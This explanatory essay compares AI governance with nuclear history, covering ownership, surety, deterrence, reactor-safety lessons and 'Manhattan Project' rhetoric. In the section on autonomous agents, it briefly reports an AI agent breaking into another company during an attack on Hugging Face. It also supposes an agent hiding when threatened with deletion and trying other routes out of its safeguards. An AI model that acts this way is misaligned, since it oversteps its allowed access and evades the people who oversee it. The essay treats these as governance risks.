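An opinion piece in Mint calls the atomic bomb and AI polar opposites, because the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, likewise notes that AI's main developers, intellectual property and money are in the private sector. Companies built 51 of the 53 notable machine-learning models that Klyman and Piliero count for 2023.

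Private companies were involved in nuclear weapons too. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, which had a financial incentive to keep Washington worried. But a contractor that built missiles couldn't decide to sell them to the public. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, finds it inconsistent that a company may develop something its own chief executive likens to nuclear material. He wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology.

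In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might later help someone harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors.

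Gibbons concedes that the checks on a president may not work well in practice. Missiles could be launched within minutes of an order, long before Congress could vote. AI companies' executives also face some outside checks, as the executive branch has been reviewing proposed model releases since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* But checks within companies have a poor record. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within a week under pressure from staff and investors. Anthropic recently went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Common Dreams, so its executives now have many more shareholders to satisfy if they want to slow down.

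The lesson of the McMahon Act does not apply to AI, because private companies own the technology, whereas the government already owned the plants that the Act put under civilian control. To do the same for AI, Congress would have to take over those companies and find officials who understood the technology. The lesson of the reactor hearings applies more strongly to AI, because a company that judges its own model has even more to gain from approving it than the old Atomic Energy Commission had from approving a reactor.

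### Keeping a weapon and selling a product

Supporters and critics of the comparison agree that chips are a bottleneck somewhat like enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero, who are mostly critical, say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power and could decide together what controls to place on advanced AI. But controlling chips does little to stop copies of a finished model from spreading.

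AI companies usually want their models to spread. Gibbons contrasts their dependence on fast, wide distribution with "surety", the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She argues that if advanced models threaten human survival, as some experts say, companies should guard them as carefully as governments guard warheads, though she isn't sure they can. Surety is most realistic for models that a company uses only internally, because its sales don't depend on distributing them.

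Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what a government gains by acquiring them. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. Inspectors who keep a country a year away from a bomb have succeeded, but a country that is a year behind in AI still has last year's models. This weakens the case for modelling AI governance on non-proliferation, although some AI dangers do have thresholds. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a virus is dangerous even if better models exist elsewhere.

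### Machines that don't wait for orders

A warhead does nothing until someone arms and launches it, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal. In the attack on Hugging Face, those steps included breaking into another company. Gibbons concludes that surety is much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Deterrence doesn't help much with AI agents. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, asks whether anyone can deter an AI, since deterrence depends on being able to hurt the opponent. A government may hold back because it fears for its cities, but an AI agent has none, and nobody knows whether a threat to delete it would restrain it or give it a reason to hide. Governments could still deter each other from using AI in an attack if they could tell who was responsible.

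An AI system can go wrong without anyone giving an order, as a reactor can, so reactors are a better comparison than bombs in this respect. Reactor engineers prepared for accidents with backup pumps, containment buildings and lists of possible failures. Unlike water leaking from a reactor, however, an AI agent that fails to get out one way may try another, so its developer can't assume that two safeguards will fail independently. Developers can still list possible failures as the engineers did, but calculations of how likely they are will be much less reliable.

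### Pressure, cost and luck

Even if AI were much more like nuclear technology, the nuclear order might not be a good model. According to the Foreign Affairs article that Digi24 summarises, people give the nuclear order's institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. China and France, which already had bombs, didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

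The article also attributes part of the record to luck. Minval Politika's Russian version says that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war, but we can't tell from that record whether the system is safe or is dangerous and has been lucky so far. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting this far without one would still have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent.

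AI governance would depend on some of the same pressures as nuclear governance. The United States can restrict access to chips, as it once threatened to withdraw military support, but it has less influence over China than it had over Taiwan. Cost is also a weaker barrier than it was for nuclear weapons, because the price of matching an existing AI model falls every year.

### Which year is it?

People who draw lessons from nuclear history can reach very different advice depending on where they start.

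- **1939:** Szilard's campaign for secrecy supports restraint, but the letter to Roosevelt that he helped to write in August supports racing.
- **1945:** A reader of the Franck Report would tell rivals about a new technology before using it, while Stalin drew the lesson that he had to catch up.
- **1946:** The failure of the Baruch Plan might persuade an optimist to make a bold offer earlier, and a sceptic to avoid any plan that lets one side keep its lead.
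- **1968:** An AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would limit who can join the leaders and offer everyone else something in return.
- **1979:** The advice from Three Mile Island is to collect reports of small failures from every company and give a regulator the power to shut systems down.

The writer Sebastian Mallaby draws his comparison from the late 1940s. In an interview on the Council on Foreign Relations website, he says a somewhat stronger China might make AI safer, because the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. But the United States bombed Japan at the end of a long war, then kept its monopoly for four years without dropping another bomb. The world came closest to nuclear war in 1962, when both the United States and the Soviet Union had plenty of bombs. In The Free Press, the historian Niall Ferguson looks back to Henry Kissinger's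 1957 book, which argued that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons were too dangerous to be credible. Ferguson wants someone to write an equally clear book about AI.

Experts and officials who discuss superintelligence often turn to the Manhattan Project, the American nuclear monopoly and deterrence, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. These weapons comparisons get more attention than the reactor accident of 1979, although comparing AI with the accident requires the fewest assumptions. A company can learn from a small failure before it becomes a large one without believing that AI is like a bomb or that China can be trusted.

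### A "Manhattan Project for AI"

Some American officials use the same history to argue for developing AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. His department later posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The White House has also linked the Manhattan Project to its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

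The argument is that a dangerous weapon was coming anyway and it was better for a democracy to get it first. This argument deserves a serious answer because China is a more capable rival in AI than Germany turned out to be in nuclear physics. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also starts from the view that AI could greatly increase a state's power.

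The same history also counts against racing. The German threat had largely faded by the time the Manhattan Project was fully under way, as Common Dreams points out in an article against a second one. Einstein later called signing the 1939 letter his greatest regret, Gibbons writes. The nuclear race at least had an end, since a bomb either works or doesn't, while a company or country that builds the best AI model has to build a better one a few months later.

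The phrase also misdescribes most of what officials are doing. The Manhattan Project built a bomb that the government owned, in a war that Congress had declared. A commentary published on CAFE, a legal analysis site, contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, which involves private partners on commercial terms that the government hasn't settled. The author thinks the rhetoric makes anyone who questions such arrangements look naive about the threat. Tooze adds that the wartime project began an era of government-funded university science, which the Trump administration strongly opposes.

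A real Manhattan Project for AI would put the leading researchers and their models under government control. It might improve security and remove the pressure to release products. It would also bring back the secrecy that kept Szilard's petition from Truman, and it would give rival governments a good reason to start their own.

### The conditions behind the lessons

| Lesson from nuclear history | Condition it needed | Does AI meet it? |
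|---|---|---|
| Withholding results can slow a rival | Few laboratories, little spying, and a rival that relies on journals | Mostly no. Competitors often match a new method within months |
| Refusal can stop a project | Workers or suppliers that the project can't replace | Rarely. A few senior researchers, or briefly the company with the best model |
| Public information can change policy | Harm that outsiders can measure and ordinary people care about | Partly. Outsiders can test released models but not internal ones |
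| A separate regulator can make accidents less harmful | Expert staff and the power to shut a plant down | Partly in the European Union, but not in the United States |
| Companies can inspect one another | A shared reputation, few trade secrets at stake and a strong regulator | Only the shared reputation |
| Controlling a material limits who can build the technology | A scarce input that inspectors can count | Yes for the largest training runs, no for copied or small models |
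| Inspectors can allow peaceful use and forbid military use | A boundary that governments accept and inspectors can measure | Not yet |
| Rival powers can agree to limit everyone else | A shared interest, and no need to open their own programmes to each other | Only partly, because the most capable models are their own |
| Deterrence can prevent an attack | A known opponent with something to lose | Between governments, if they can trace the attack. Doubtful for an AI agent |
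| Getting there first brings security | A real rival, a clear finish and a lead that lasts | A real rival, but no clear finish and only a short lead |
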